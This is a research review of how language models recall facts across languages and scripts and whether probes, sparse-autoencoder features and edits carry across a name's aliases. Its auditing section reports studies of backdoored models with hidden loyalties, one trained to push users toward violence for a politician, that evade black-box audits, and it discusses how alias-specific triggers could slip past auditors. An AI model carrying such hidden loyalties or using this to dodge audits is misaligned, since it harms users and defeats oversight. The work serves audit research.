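In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most failures to the second stage. They had Llama-3.2 3B complete sentences stating 477 facts, in English and five other languages. The model got only 21% right in the five other languages. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt. In 22% of the wrong cases, the right English answer was the top prediction at layer 21 of 28, but the model failed to produce it in the language of the prompt. In the other 78%, that answer wasn't the top prediction at that layer, so they concluded that the model hadn't retrieved the fact.

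This split depends heavily on the layer chosen. In the cases the model got wrong, the right English answer was on top 12% of the time at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. Some of the later matches may be accidental, because the researchers counted any fragment of the English answer as a match. The absence of an English answer also doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to retrieve the fact, since the correct English answer wasn't on top at layer 21 in almost a quarter of the cases the model got right.

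Other measurements also suggest that retrieval is weaker in languages other than English. The top prediction at the end of the prompt is often a word for the type of fact, such as "religion", before it is an answer such as "Buddhism". At layer 16, the top prediction was such a word for 43% of English prompts and 33% of the others. Switching off the five attention heads most important for a type of fact in English also hurt performance on the non-English questions that the model had answered correctly. It had little effect on the questions the model had got wrong, which suggests that the model made little use of those heads when answering them.

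Lu and colleagues tried to repair retrieval by adding a "recall vector" at layer 3. They made it by averaging hidden states across all languages and types of fact, using prompts that included five worked examples. Adding the vector raised accuracy outside English from 20% to 39% on their test questions. They used the same vector for every question, so it couldn't have identified which country フランス refers to. In the cases it fixed, the model probably could already identify the entity and had already stored the fact.

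But the vector may mainly have made the task clearer. It also raised accuracy in English, from 61% to 72%, and giving the model five worked examples directly helped even more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama model averaged 65% across 17 languages, using different facts and three examples per prompt. Some of the 78% may therefore be cases where the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer to give.

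Errors in the questions could also have contributed. In the printed examples, the French question about Brazil's currency calls the country "Brasil", its Spanish name, while the Spanish one uses the French name, "Brésil".

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. The researchers removed every mention of certain entities from the Persian part of the training data, left the English part alone, and asked the model about those entities in Persian. Very few facts carried over, and only for entities mentioned often in English, though frequent mentions did not guarantee transfer. The model may have failed to retrieve facts it had learned. But it had also never seen those entities' names in Persian text, so it may have failed at the first stage, identifying whom or what the question was about.

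### Writing the answer in the right language

Wang and colleagues attribute failures mainly to the third stage. They used the logit lens to track the rank of the right answer across the layers of Llama-2 7B, both in English and in the language of the question. Both versions began to rise around layer 12. From layer 28 of 32, the English version fell while the version in the question's language kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end, as Toronto did in the Chinese question.

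They tested whether skipping the last layers would help. For each language, they fitted a linear map

f(h) = Wh + b

from the hidden state at layer 30 to the final one, using 25 correctly answered facts of each type. Replacing the last layers with this map raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, and a similar map raised it from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The improvement corresponds to about 15% of each model's errors. Since the change of language begins around layer 28, a shortcut from layer 30 bypasses only the end of it and could miss errors that arise earlier.

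Translating the questions into English and the answers back with Google Translate reduced Llama-2's accuracy to 53.9%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a correct answer would count as wrong if it used a different name from the expected one.

*PolyFact* (2026) gives a Spanish example of the same failure, in which a model retrieves "London" but doesn't produce "Londres". Further training that rewarded consistent answers across languages made the Spanish name overtake the English one in the later layers.

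Lu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 3B could often translate answers that it failed to produce when asked for the fact. It translated 56% of the answers correctly on request. To make it use this ability when recalling facts, they subtracted its average hidden state on recall prompts from its average on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. Among cases where the right English answer was already on top, the share that the model expressed correctly rose from 40% to 68%, averaged over the five languages. The table shows overall accuracy with this translation vector, with the recall vector, and with both:

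| Language | Neither vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 6% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Chinese | 2% | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| Korean | 10% | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| French | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Spanish | 36% | 41% | 54% | 53% |

In Japanese, the translation vector added 13 points and the recall vector 25, but together they added only 27. If each had repaired a different set of failures, the total would have been closer to 38. The translation vector also doubled the share of Japanese questions for which the right English answer ranked first, from 12% to 24%, although it was meant to help only after that point. The two vectors therefore don't cleanly separate the second stage from the third.

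### Why researchers blame different stages

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers studied different failures. Wang and colleagues looked at questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This excludes facts that the model couldn't recall in either language, which makes late failures look more common. Lu and colleagues included every failure outside English, and their prompts had no examples of the kind of answer they wanted. Liu and colleagues changed only the subject's name, so their remedy could reveal a problem with names but couldn't rule out later problems.

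The task matters too. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reports strong effects at a name in the middle layers, not the final ones, when a model has to decide whether two names refer to the same entity. That task barely involves the third stage, because the model doesn't have to translate an answer.

Which stage causes the most trouble probably also depends on the name and the language. Llama 3.1 8B's results in Telugu suggest that the main difficulty is the name. Llama-3.2 3B's results in Chinese suggest that it is the third stage, because with neither vector added, the model got every test question wrong for which the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. The first stage should usually be easy for "France" in Japanese because フランス is a common word. A small company's Japanese name may be too rare for the model to connect with anything it learned in English.

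To help find which stage failed, an auditor could ask each missed question again in two ways, first with the English name added in brackets, then with only the original name but a request to answer in English. If only the first version works, the name is the likely cause. If only the second works, the model probably knew the answer but couldn't express it in the original language. If neither works, the model may have failed to retrieve the fact or may never have learned it. The test also needs a control that adds an unrelated English word, because the presence of English could itself improve retrieval.

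This check would be useful before attributing uneven knowledge to bias. A model might answer fewer questions in Japanese about Georgia than about France because it is biased against Georgia, or because the country's Japanese name, ジョージア, is also the Japanese name of the US state.

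## The same name in a different script

Translating a name usually changes both its language and its script, so it can be hard to tell which change caused a failure. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal and colleagues changed only the script of the names in each question. They took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata. Each pair consists of two names for one person, such as "Subhas Chandra Bose" and "Netaji", the title by which many Indians know this leader of the Indian independence movement. Each name has an established spelling in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi.

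For every true pair, the researchers made a false one by replacing the second name with that of another person, nearly always someone with the same occupation. Lady Gaga, for example, was paired with Reese Witherspoon. They asked the model in Marathi, Hindi or English whether the two names refer to the same person, using three wordings in each language. The model had to answer A or B. They asked each question twice, swapping the meanings of A and B the second time, so a model that always chose A would get exactly half right.

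The table shows the results for questions in Marathi, except for Llama. With two of the three wordings in Marathi, Llama mostly answered with the same letter regardless of the question, so only its English results are informative.

| Model | True pairs accepted, Devanagari | True pairs accepted, Latin | False pairs rejected, Devanagari | False pairs rejected, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% | 35.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
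| Mistral-Small 24B | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 75.2% | 82.0% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (English questions) | 47.9% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 93.7% |

Qwen and Mistral-Small answered "no" far too often, even when the names were in Latin script. Gemma had the opposite bias and accepted three-quarters of the false pairs in Devanagari. Sarvam-M, a Mistral model adapted to Indian languages, had a much smaller gap between scripts than Mistral-Small, but it accepted about a third of the false pairs. It is based on a later version of Mistral-Small than the one in the table, so the adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

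The researchers repeated the test on Qwen with 374 of the same people, using their names in the script of Malayalam, a South Indian language unrelated to Marathi. With questions in Malayalam, Qwen accepted 5.3% of true pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin script. With questions in Marathi about the same people, it accepted 10.4% in Devanagari and 41.0% in Latin. Three-quarters of the Malayalam names were transliterated automatically. A Malayalam speaker checked them, but some may be correct spellings that people rarely use, which could explain part of why the gap between scripts was larger in Malayalam.

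### Telling pairs apart and answering "yes"

Qwen's answer depends on the difference between its final scores for the two letters:

m = z_yes − z_no.

The model answers "yes" when m is above zero, so it can reject a true pair for two reasons. It may be unable to tell true pairs from false ones and give both similar scores. Or it may give true pairs higher scores than false ones, but still below zero.

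AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model tells the pairs apart, wherever the threshold for "yes" lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(m_true > m_false) + ½ P(m_true = m_false).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three true pairs score −1, −2 and −5, and three false pairs score −4, −6 and −8. With a threshold of 0, the model answers "no" to every pair. The true pair still has the higher score in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.89. Lowering the threshold to −3 would make the model accept two of the three true pairs and still reject every false one.

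Qwen's Malayalam results follow this pattern. The model rejected almost every true pair, but its AUROC was 0.925. The AUROC with Latin names was 0.990, so the script affected the ranking too. The false pair ranked above the true pair in 7.5% of comparisons with Malayalam names, compared with 1.0% with Latin names.

To see how much of the problem the threshold could explain, the researchers added a single constant to every score. They chose it on a separate set of people and tested it on 120 others, using Devanagari names and questions in Marathi. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs, rose from 0.525 to 0.879. A probe that they had trained only on hidden states from Latin names reached 0.933. The constant therefore recovered

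(0.879 − 0.525) / (0.933 − 0.525) = 0.87,

or 87% of the gap between the model's own answers and the probe. The share of true pairs accepted rose from 6% to 81%, and the share of false pairs accepted rose from 1% to 5%.

Mixing the scripts also changed how often Qwen accepted a pair. When the question was in English, it accepted 66.0% of true pairs with the first name in Latin script and the second in Devanagari, compared with 56.3% when both were in Latin. It was no better at ranking the mixed pairs, so it was just more likely to answer "yes" to them.

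Qwen rarely answers "yes" when asked about aliases in Devanagari or Malayalam, so comparing its scores for true and false pairs is a fairer test of whether it recognizes them than counting "yes" answers. The same comparison would have helped with Pythia-12B, which mostly answered "no" when asked to confirm that one name was an alias of another.

### How much spelling explains

Many of the true pairs are a longer and a shorter form of one name, so a model could do well by comparing spellings. The researchers trained a simple classifier on five measures of how alike the two Devanagari names look. It had no information about the people, but its balanced accuracy was 0.933, the same as the probe's. A high score from the probe, or a high AUROC, is therefore weak evidence that Qwen encodes who the people are.

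To make spelling less useful, they chose new false pairs whose names were spelled about as similarly as those in the true pairs. On the 120 test people, the spelling classifier fell to 0.796, while a retrained probe scored 0.908. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond those five measures, though that information could still include subtler spelling patterns or how familiar a name is. However, the match in similarity was close for only 144 of the 601 pairs, 25 of them in the test set, because an unrelated name rarely looks as much like "Indira Gandhi" as "Indira" does.

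The two names in those 144 true pairs are less similar than usual. Qwen's AUROC on them was about 0.75 in Devanagari and 0.90 in Latin, a much wider gap than the 0.04 across all 601 pairs. When spelling gives little help, as with Bose and "Netaji", Devanagari seems to impair Qwen's ability to recognize a match, which moving the threshold wouldn't fix. The gap between scripts in the share of pairs accepted was also widest for the least similar names, at 31 percentage points, compared with 21 for the most similar.

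### Where Qwen compares the two names

Gopal and colleagues used activation patching to find where the script makes a difference. They selected true pairs that Qwen always rejected in Devanagari but always accepted when at least one name was in Latin. Only 12 of the test pairs qualified with questions in Marathi, 15 in Hindi and 24 in English. The researchers copied hidden states from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in m over layers 10 to 18 of 28:

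| Where the state was copied | Marathi | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Second name | 2.66 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| Question mark | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| End of the prompt | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

The second name is the first position where the model has processed both names and can compare them. Swapping the names left the effect at the second position. Copying the attention outputs there raised m much more than copying the MLP outputs (5.41 compared with 0.51 in Marathi), as expected if attention brings in information about the first name. By layer 18, most of the effect had moved to later tokens.

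Copying a single layer rarely changed the answer, but copying the states at both names and the question mark throughout layers 12 to 17 changed it for 50% of the Marathi pairs, 60% of the Hindi ones and 71% of the English ones.

The state at the second name may reflect whether the names match more than who the person is. In Marathi, copying it from a question about the right person raised m by 2.09 more than copying it from a question about someone else, but Hindi and English showed no clear difference. The second name also had more effect than the first when the researchers used invented people, whom the model could not have learned about. These results therefore don't give an auditor good reason to treat the second name as the place where Qwen stores a person's identity.

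In Mistral-Small, the second name again mattered more than the first, but the effects were roughly a tenth as large as in Qwen. In Gemma, with questions in Marathi, the question mark had a larger peak effect than the second name.

#### A vector that mostly moves the threshold

The researchers then tried to improve Qwen's answers without using the Latin names of the people being tested. At each layer, they calculated

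a = mean(h_LD + h_DL − 2h_DD)

over 361 training pairs. Here h is the hidden state at the second name, and its two letters give the scripts of the first and second names, L for Latin and D for Devanagari. The vector a is thus the average change from putting the first name into Latin plus the average change from doing the same to the second. They scaled it and added it at the second name in layers 12 to 17.

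With the vector, Qwen accepted 33.5% of the true pairs for the 120 test people, up from 6.5%, and rejected 98.5% of the false pairs, down slightly from 99.4%. Its acceptance rate for true pairs was close to the 34.0% it reached without the vector when the same pairs were in Latin script, though this may not mean that the vector fixed the problem.

But AUROC rose by only 0.003, well within the margin of error. Adding a constant to m, with no change inside the model, raised acceptance to 31.2%. (The earlier constant reached 81% partly because the researchers let it accept more false pairs, and partly because they averaged the scores from all six versions of a question before counting the answer.) The vector also raised acceptance of Latin pairs, from 34.0% to 62.9%, so the gap between the scripts remained. It slightly improved the ranking on two of the three wordings, which a constant can't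 do, but most of the gain came from making Qwen more likely to say "yes" overall.

### Tokens and familiar spellings

Qwen splits the average Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens and the average Latin name into 5.7. The extra tokens may make Devanagari names harder to recognize, because a model has to join the pieces before it can identify the person. When Qwen read a Devanagari name on its own, the closest of 601 Latin names at layer 8 was the right one for 41% of names with up to 10 tokens, but for only 17% of those with more than 20.

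However, the number of extra tokens a pair needs in Devanagari correlates only weakly (0.15) with how much its score gains from Latin spelling. Gemma and Llama split the same names into 9 or 10 tokens, and their answers also depend on the script.

The researchers tested this directly by romanizing the names, that is, converting them to Latin letters, with five automatic schemes. This cut the average length to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. The table gives Qwen's balanced accuracy:

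| Language of the question | Devanagari | Automatic romanization | Usual Latin spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.537 | 0.523–0.548 | 0.706 |
| Hindi | 0.546 | 0.508–0.525 | 0.748 |
| English | 0.667 | 0.550–0.579 | 0.781 |

Automatic romanization didn't reliably help, and in English it made the answers worse. One scheme turns "George Eliot" into "jorja iliyata" and "Narendra Modi" into "naremdra modi". None of the five schemes produced the usual Latin spelling for more than 4.5% of names. A familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more than the alphabet or the number of tokens, although these schemes also introduce errors, such as vowels that nobody pronounces. The researchers didn't test plausible but uncommon spellings, which would show whether Qwen has trouble with unfamiliar names or only with wrong ones.

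The experiment covers only people, so it can't show whether the more familiar names of countries cause less trouble.

The advantage of Latin letters also depends on the tokenizer and the kind of text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a tokenizer built for Indian languages that needs 1.84 times as many tokens for romanized text as for the original script. *Script Gap* (2025) reports that five models did worse on health questions in Indian languages when the same messages were in Latin letters, by an average of 5.4 points. Unlike most Hindi sentences, a person's name often has one standard Latin spelling that appears throughout English texts.

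### Romanized words inside the model

A model might also romanize words internally. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 7B as it translated the French word for "door" into Hindi. Pieces of *darwaza*, the Hindi word in Latin letters, appeared in layers 20 to 29 before the model wrote it in Devanagari. In Gemma 2 9B, they found romanized pieces in the last ten layers for all seven languages they measured except Chinese.

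These pieces were uncommon. At any layer, a romanized piece had a probability above 10% in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and about 20% for the last token. The test would also be ambiguous for names. "Gandhi" is both the romanized Hindi spelling and the usual English one, so finding it in a middle layer wouldn't show whether the model had romanized the name or translated it.

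Saji and colleagues also copied hidden states for common words such as "elephant" into a prompt for translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The model gave the Italian word for "elephant" almost the same probability whether the copied state came from the Hindi word written in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The model thus seems to represent a common word's meaning in much the same way in both scripts.

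This is consistent with Qwen's poor results on names. The words were simple, and the researchers romanized them with a trained transliteration model, which probably gives more natural spellings than "jorja iliyata". They also measured the probability of a translation, so a bias towards answering "no" couldn't affect the result.

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison, because people regularly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and can convert one to the other by rule. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features active at the end of 30 sentences in five Gemma 3 models. The overlap J, which Lindsey and colleagues also used for translations, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. In the largest model, the figures were 0.65 and about 0.21. Both spellings are familiar in Serbian, so this fits the idea that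 familiarity matters more than the script itself. But the two scripts don't share all their features, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that features labelled for a meaning fail to activate on it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin.

Choosing an output script appears to be a separate, later step. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found five attention heads, between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32, that strongly influence this choice. Copying these heads' activations from a Devanagari prompt throughout an answer switched the output from romanized Hindi to Devanagari every time. The name test doesn't involve this step because its answer is only A or B.

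### Names alone in newer models

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked newer models whether pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world belong to the same person. They tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen3-8B and three versions of GPT-5.6, which could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". For 108 pairs, they also gave the models a description of the person behind each name, based on that name's source. This raised accuracy by 13 to 94 percentage points, depending on the model.

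Half of the pairs were true matches, so guessing "same" or "different" would have given about 50%. The model that gained 94 points must have got no more than 6% right from the names alone, almost certainly because it usually answered "ambiguous". Its low score therefore reflects how much evidence it required before choosing "same" or "different", and we can infer little from it about whether the model could tell the pairs apart.

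In five of the pairs, two different people had exactly the same name, such as "Oghul Qaimish". None of the models got any of these right from the names alone, but with the descriptions they got 24 of 25 answers right. Names also misled Qwen3-8B on ten pairs of different people, which it correctly separated from the descriptions alone but wrongly merged when it saw the names as well.

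## Whether probes, features and edits made for one name reach the others

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model secretly favours the United States. The auditor trains a probe on English sentences that contain "the United States" or "America", then runs it over the model's conversations to choose which ones to read. The probe detects nearly every mention in new sentences with those two names. But people also write "USA", "Washington" and 美国 ("United States"), and the auditor doesn't know how many of those mentions the probe misses.

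The favouritism may also depend on the name. Training that makes a model favour "the United States" might not affect its answers about 美国, in which case it matters little to the auditor if a probe misses the Chinese name. Missing a name is a serious problem when the favouritism extends to it.

### What published audits report about names

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users towards violence or sabotage when it would benefit one particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in at most 1% of conversations about eight other politicians.

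This precision came from training conversations about rival politicians in which the model refused to help. Lamerton and Roger also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on data without any refusals. It showed the loyalty in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, though they think the true figure is closer to 13 because their automatic judge made mistakes. Most of these cases involved politicians similar to the intended one, so the model seems to have learned to favour a type of politician.

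Their main text reports no tests with aliases or in other languages. But if a model can learn from refusals to ignore a politician's allies, it could presumably also learn to ignore every name for that politician except one. An auditor who tried only the usual name might then find nothing.

Lamerton and Roger's audits examined only what the models wrote. Auditors using five standard techniques never detected the loyalty when they didn't know which politician the model favoured. When they knew the politician, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of plausible politicians and plausible triggers, but warn that the number of conversations needed grows quickly. With 10 politicians, 10 triggers and 20 conversations per combination, an auditor would need 2,000. Trying five names for each politician would raise that to 10,000.

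For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. That measure can't show whether the preference is equally strong when a user writes "Moscow", "the Kremlin" or Россия ("Russia").

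Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator very little, but this isn't good evidence about how well features detect names, because the tool showed the features that were active on 50 generic prompts. A feature for Russia is unlikely to be active on a prompt that doesn't mention the country.

### Why a country's feature misses some mentions

One reason a sparse-autoencoder feature for "the United States" can miss mentions of the country is feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide up what looks like one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one sparse autoencoder, they found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A country's feature could split by language in the same way.

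An auditor can deal with splitting by using all the relevant features, but has to find them first. Chanin and colleagues found them by training a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score sharply, the concept has probably split. The auditor may also have no general feature to start from. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole.

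Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature specific to "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the direction for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of that direction to the hidden state as the first feature normally would.

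To check that this affected the model's behavior, the researchers switched off the "short" feature, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, switching off the rest had no significant effect, so the feature had taken over indicating the first letter.

The same thing could happen with "USA", because every mention of "USA" in this sense is also a mention of the country. Suppose the model represents the country with a direction p and the abbreviation with a direction c. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The hidden state at "USA" is then

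h = p + c.

Sparse autoencoders are often trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Separate features for p and c would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along p + c would rebuild the hidden state equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the country's feature is inactive on "USA".

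Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity wasn't enough to prevent it. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example. Because India is in Asia, a dictionary may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India".

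*SAEBench* (2025) describes how a "starts with S" feature might work on 95% of words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A feature for a country could similarly miss every use of one alias. The usual measure, the absorption score, wouldn't reveal this. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines the score as the share of a concept's cases that its main feature misses and other features cover. If "USA" makes up 5% of the mentions of a country and another feature absorbs all of them, the score is only 5%.

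*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* describes a method for finding absorption that starts with cases where a linear probe detects a concept but the concept's main feature is inactive. It then looks for another active feature that points in the probe's direction. For a country, this works only on names that the probe detects, so if an English-trained probe fails on 美国, the method can't find absorption there.

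The probes in Chanin and colleagues' experiment also detected first letters better than any single feature did, which is a reason to start with a probe when labelled examples are available. That task involves spelling, though, so the gap could be larger or smaller for countries.

### Detectors trained in other languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether classifiers that detect toxic English text also work in other languages. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active, and trained a simple classifier on them. The table compares classifiers trained on English with classifiers trained on the test language. The last column gives the overlap J between the 20 most useful features for the test language and the 20 for English.

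| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the test language | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Gallifant and colleagues summarize the loss as 15–20%, but these figures imply a range from 9% for Russian to 31% for Chinese. If toxic and harmless texts were equally common, guessing would score about 0.5, so the English classifier was of little use in Chinese.

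The overlaps are also low. Two lists of 20 features that share k features have an overlap of

J = k / (40 − k).

An overlap of 0.06 corresponds to about two shared features, and 0.24 to about eight. These overlaps don't prove that the model represents toxicity differently in each language, because if several features carry much the same information, two classifiers can rely on different ones.

The drop in F1 may have more to do with the texts than with the model. German is closer to English than Russian is and uses the same alphabet, but its score fell more. Translating the texts into English made almost no difference, with an F1 of 0.593 for Chinese. The people who labelled the Chinese texts may have had a different idea of what counts as toxic, and translation could have removed some of the insults. A country is a better-defined target, because annotators are more likely to agree on whether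 美国 refers to the United States than on whether a comment is toxic.

Transfer was much better in an October 2026 study of concepts such as honesty and compassion. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had two language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 concepts and their opposites. Each pair starts from the same situation, but one story expresses the concept and the other its opposite. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states over each group of stories and subtracted one average from the other:

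v = mean(h in stories with the concept) − mean(h in stories with the opposite).

The stories are in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. When the researchers built a vector from four of these languages and tested it on the fifth, the median AUROC was between 0.997 and 0.999 in each of the three models, close to a perfect ranking.

A detector that used only vocabulary could separate the English stories nearly as well, with a median AUROC of 0.986. But English words would be of little use in Chinese, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the transfer.

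Several differences between the two studies favour the newer one. Its vectors came from four languages instead of one, and averaging over languages tends to reduce whatever is specific to any one of them. The synthetic stories also contrast their concepts more clearly than online comments do. Finally, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, as the experiments on Marathi names showed, so a vector could have an AUROC of 0.998 in Chinese and still miss most Chinese examples at a threshold chosen on English text.

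The difference vector between a concept and its opposite pointed in a slightly different direction in the Chinese stories than in the other languages, with a shift of 9–12% of the vector's length. Part of this shift was the same for many concepts, which suggests that an auditor could correct for some of it.

#### Choosing what to compare with

Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a concept's vector depends partly on what the researcher compares the concept with. If they had compared "calm" with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, the result would largely have been a vector for pleasant emotions in general.

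A detector trained to distinguish "the United States" from random text could succeed by detecting any country, or any text about politics. If it has to distinguish the United States from Canada and Britain, it must use something more specific. Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows the same effect in the behaviour of a model, which became specific to one politician only when its training included other politicians.

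### Steering in seven languages

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether their vectors could change what Qwen3-8B writes in different languages. They added 20 vectors to the model's hidden states, one at a time, while it answered three everyday questions, such as how to spend a weekend. They asked the questions in the five languages used for the stories, plus Korean and Arabic. A second model scored how clearly each answer expressed the vector's concept, from 0 to 2.

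| Language of the question | Weakest steering | Medium steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German or Spanish | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Russian, Korean or Arabic | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The scores are low everywhere, so the experiment can't show whether steering transfers between languages. At the two higher strengths, all the points came from one concept, "uses first-person", because the model kept repeating the word "I". A perfect score of 2 on one of the 20 concepts gives an average of 0.10.

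The steering was probably too strong. A difference in scaling made each setting 10 to 16 times as strong as the same setting in the main experiments, where steering worked much better. Even the weakest setting here was at least twice as strong as the strongest one there. The model also tended to switch scripts, and at the strongest setting, 75% of its output for Russian, Korean and Arabic questions was in a different script from the question.

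Schut and colleagues found that English steering vectors worked well in other languages, which is better evidence, but their vectors represented topics. An auditor would need to build a vector for favouring the United States from English sentences, add it while the model answers a Chinese question about 美国, and check whether the answer becomes more favourable. The auditor would also need to ask the same question about Canada, in case the vector simply makes the model more positive about every country.

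### Tools that describe hidden states in words

An auditor wouldn't need a separate detector for every name if a tool could reliably describe a hidden state in words. Activation oracles, one of the tools in AuditBench, are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. Ideally, an oracle would describe the hidden state at "Washington" as "the US government" in a sentence about diplomacy and as "the capital city" in a sentence about a train.

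Activation oracles were among the best AuditBench tools that use a model's internals. They improved the investigator's results on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but tools that use only the model's text did better overall. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% when it could also have the model continue many pieces of raw text.

Anthropic expressed a similar view in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the company already uses such tools in some of its monitors but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

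Aliases add another difficulty because an oracle is itself a language model and knows that "USA" means the United States. If it writes "the United States" for the hidden state at "USA", it may have read only the letters "USA" from the hidden state and made the connection itself. The same problem applies to Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens. The description can still help an auditor search for mentions of an entity, but it doesn't show that the audited model connects the two names.

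### Edits and unlearning

A detector can work on two names even if the model doesn't use what their representations have in common. Editing is a stricter test, in which a researcher changes a fact under one name and checks whether the model's answers under other names change too. Those answers should change only if the model uses the edited part when it processes the other names.

The mathematics of one editing method makes this more precise. Meng and colleagues, whose experiments traced facts to the middle-layer MLPs, also developed a method called ROME for changing one fact at a time. It treats a matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. The last token of a name produces a list of numbers k, called a key, and the matrix returns the value Wk. To edit a fact, ROME changes the matrix so that the key k* of the chosen name returns a new value v*. For another name with key k′, the edit changes the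 returned value by

s · (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text. Its inverse gives less weight to what the keys in ordinary text tend to share, so s is large only if the two names' keys share something less common.

The value of s is 1 for the edited name. Suppose a researcher edits a fact under "the United States", and s is 0.9 for "America", 0.2 for 美国 and 0.6 for "Canada" (all invented figures). Nearly the whole edit reaches "America", but the old answer probably remains under 美国. The edit also substantially affects "Canada", so a changed answer under "America" wouldn't be good evidence that the model links that name to "the United States". As with detectors, the test needs to include similar but distinct entities.

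#### Aliases

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a dataset of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. One kind checks whether the model gives the new fact when the subject is called by another name. Accuracy on this test was at least 87% in every setting, but it was usually much lower on tests of whether the fact's logical consequences had also changed.

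If a model kept a completely separate record for each alias, an edit to the record for "David Guetta" would have no effect on "Jack Back", so it is hard to explain why edits carry over between names. But many aliases are longer or shorter versions of the canonical name and may produce similar keys for that reason alone. An average over all aliases can therefore hide failures on pseudonyms and initialisms. An edit may also push a new answer more strongly than ordinary training does, and so reach names under which the model would struggle to recall other facts.

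Models can't always use a new fact about an entity when the entity is referred to in a different way. Shi's models often couldn't use a newly taught citizenship when a question described the country instead of naming it. Auditors can expect many such descriptions in real conversations.

#### Languages

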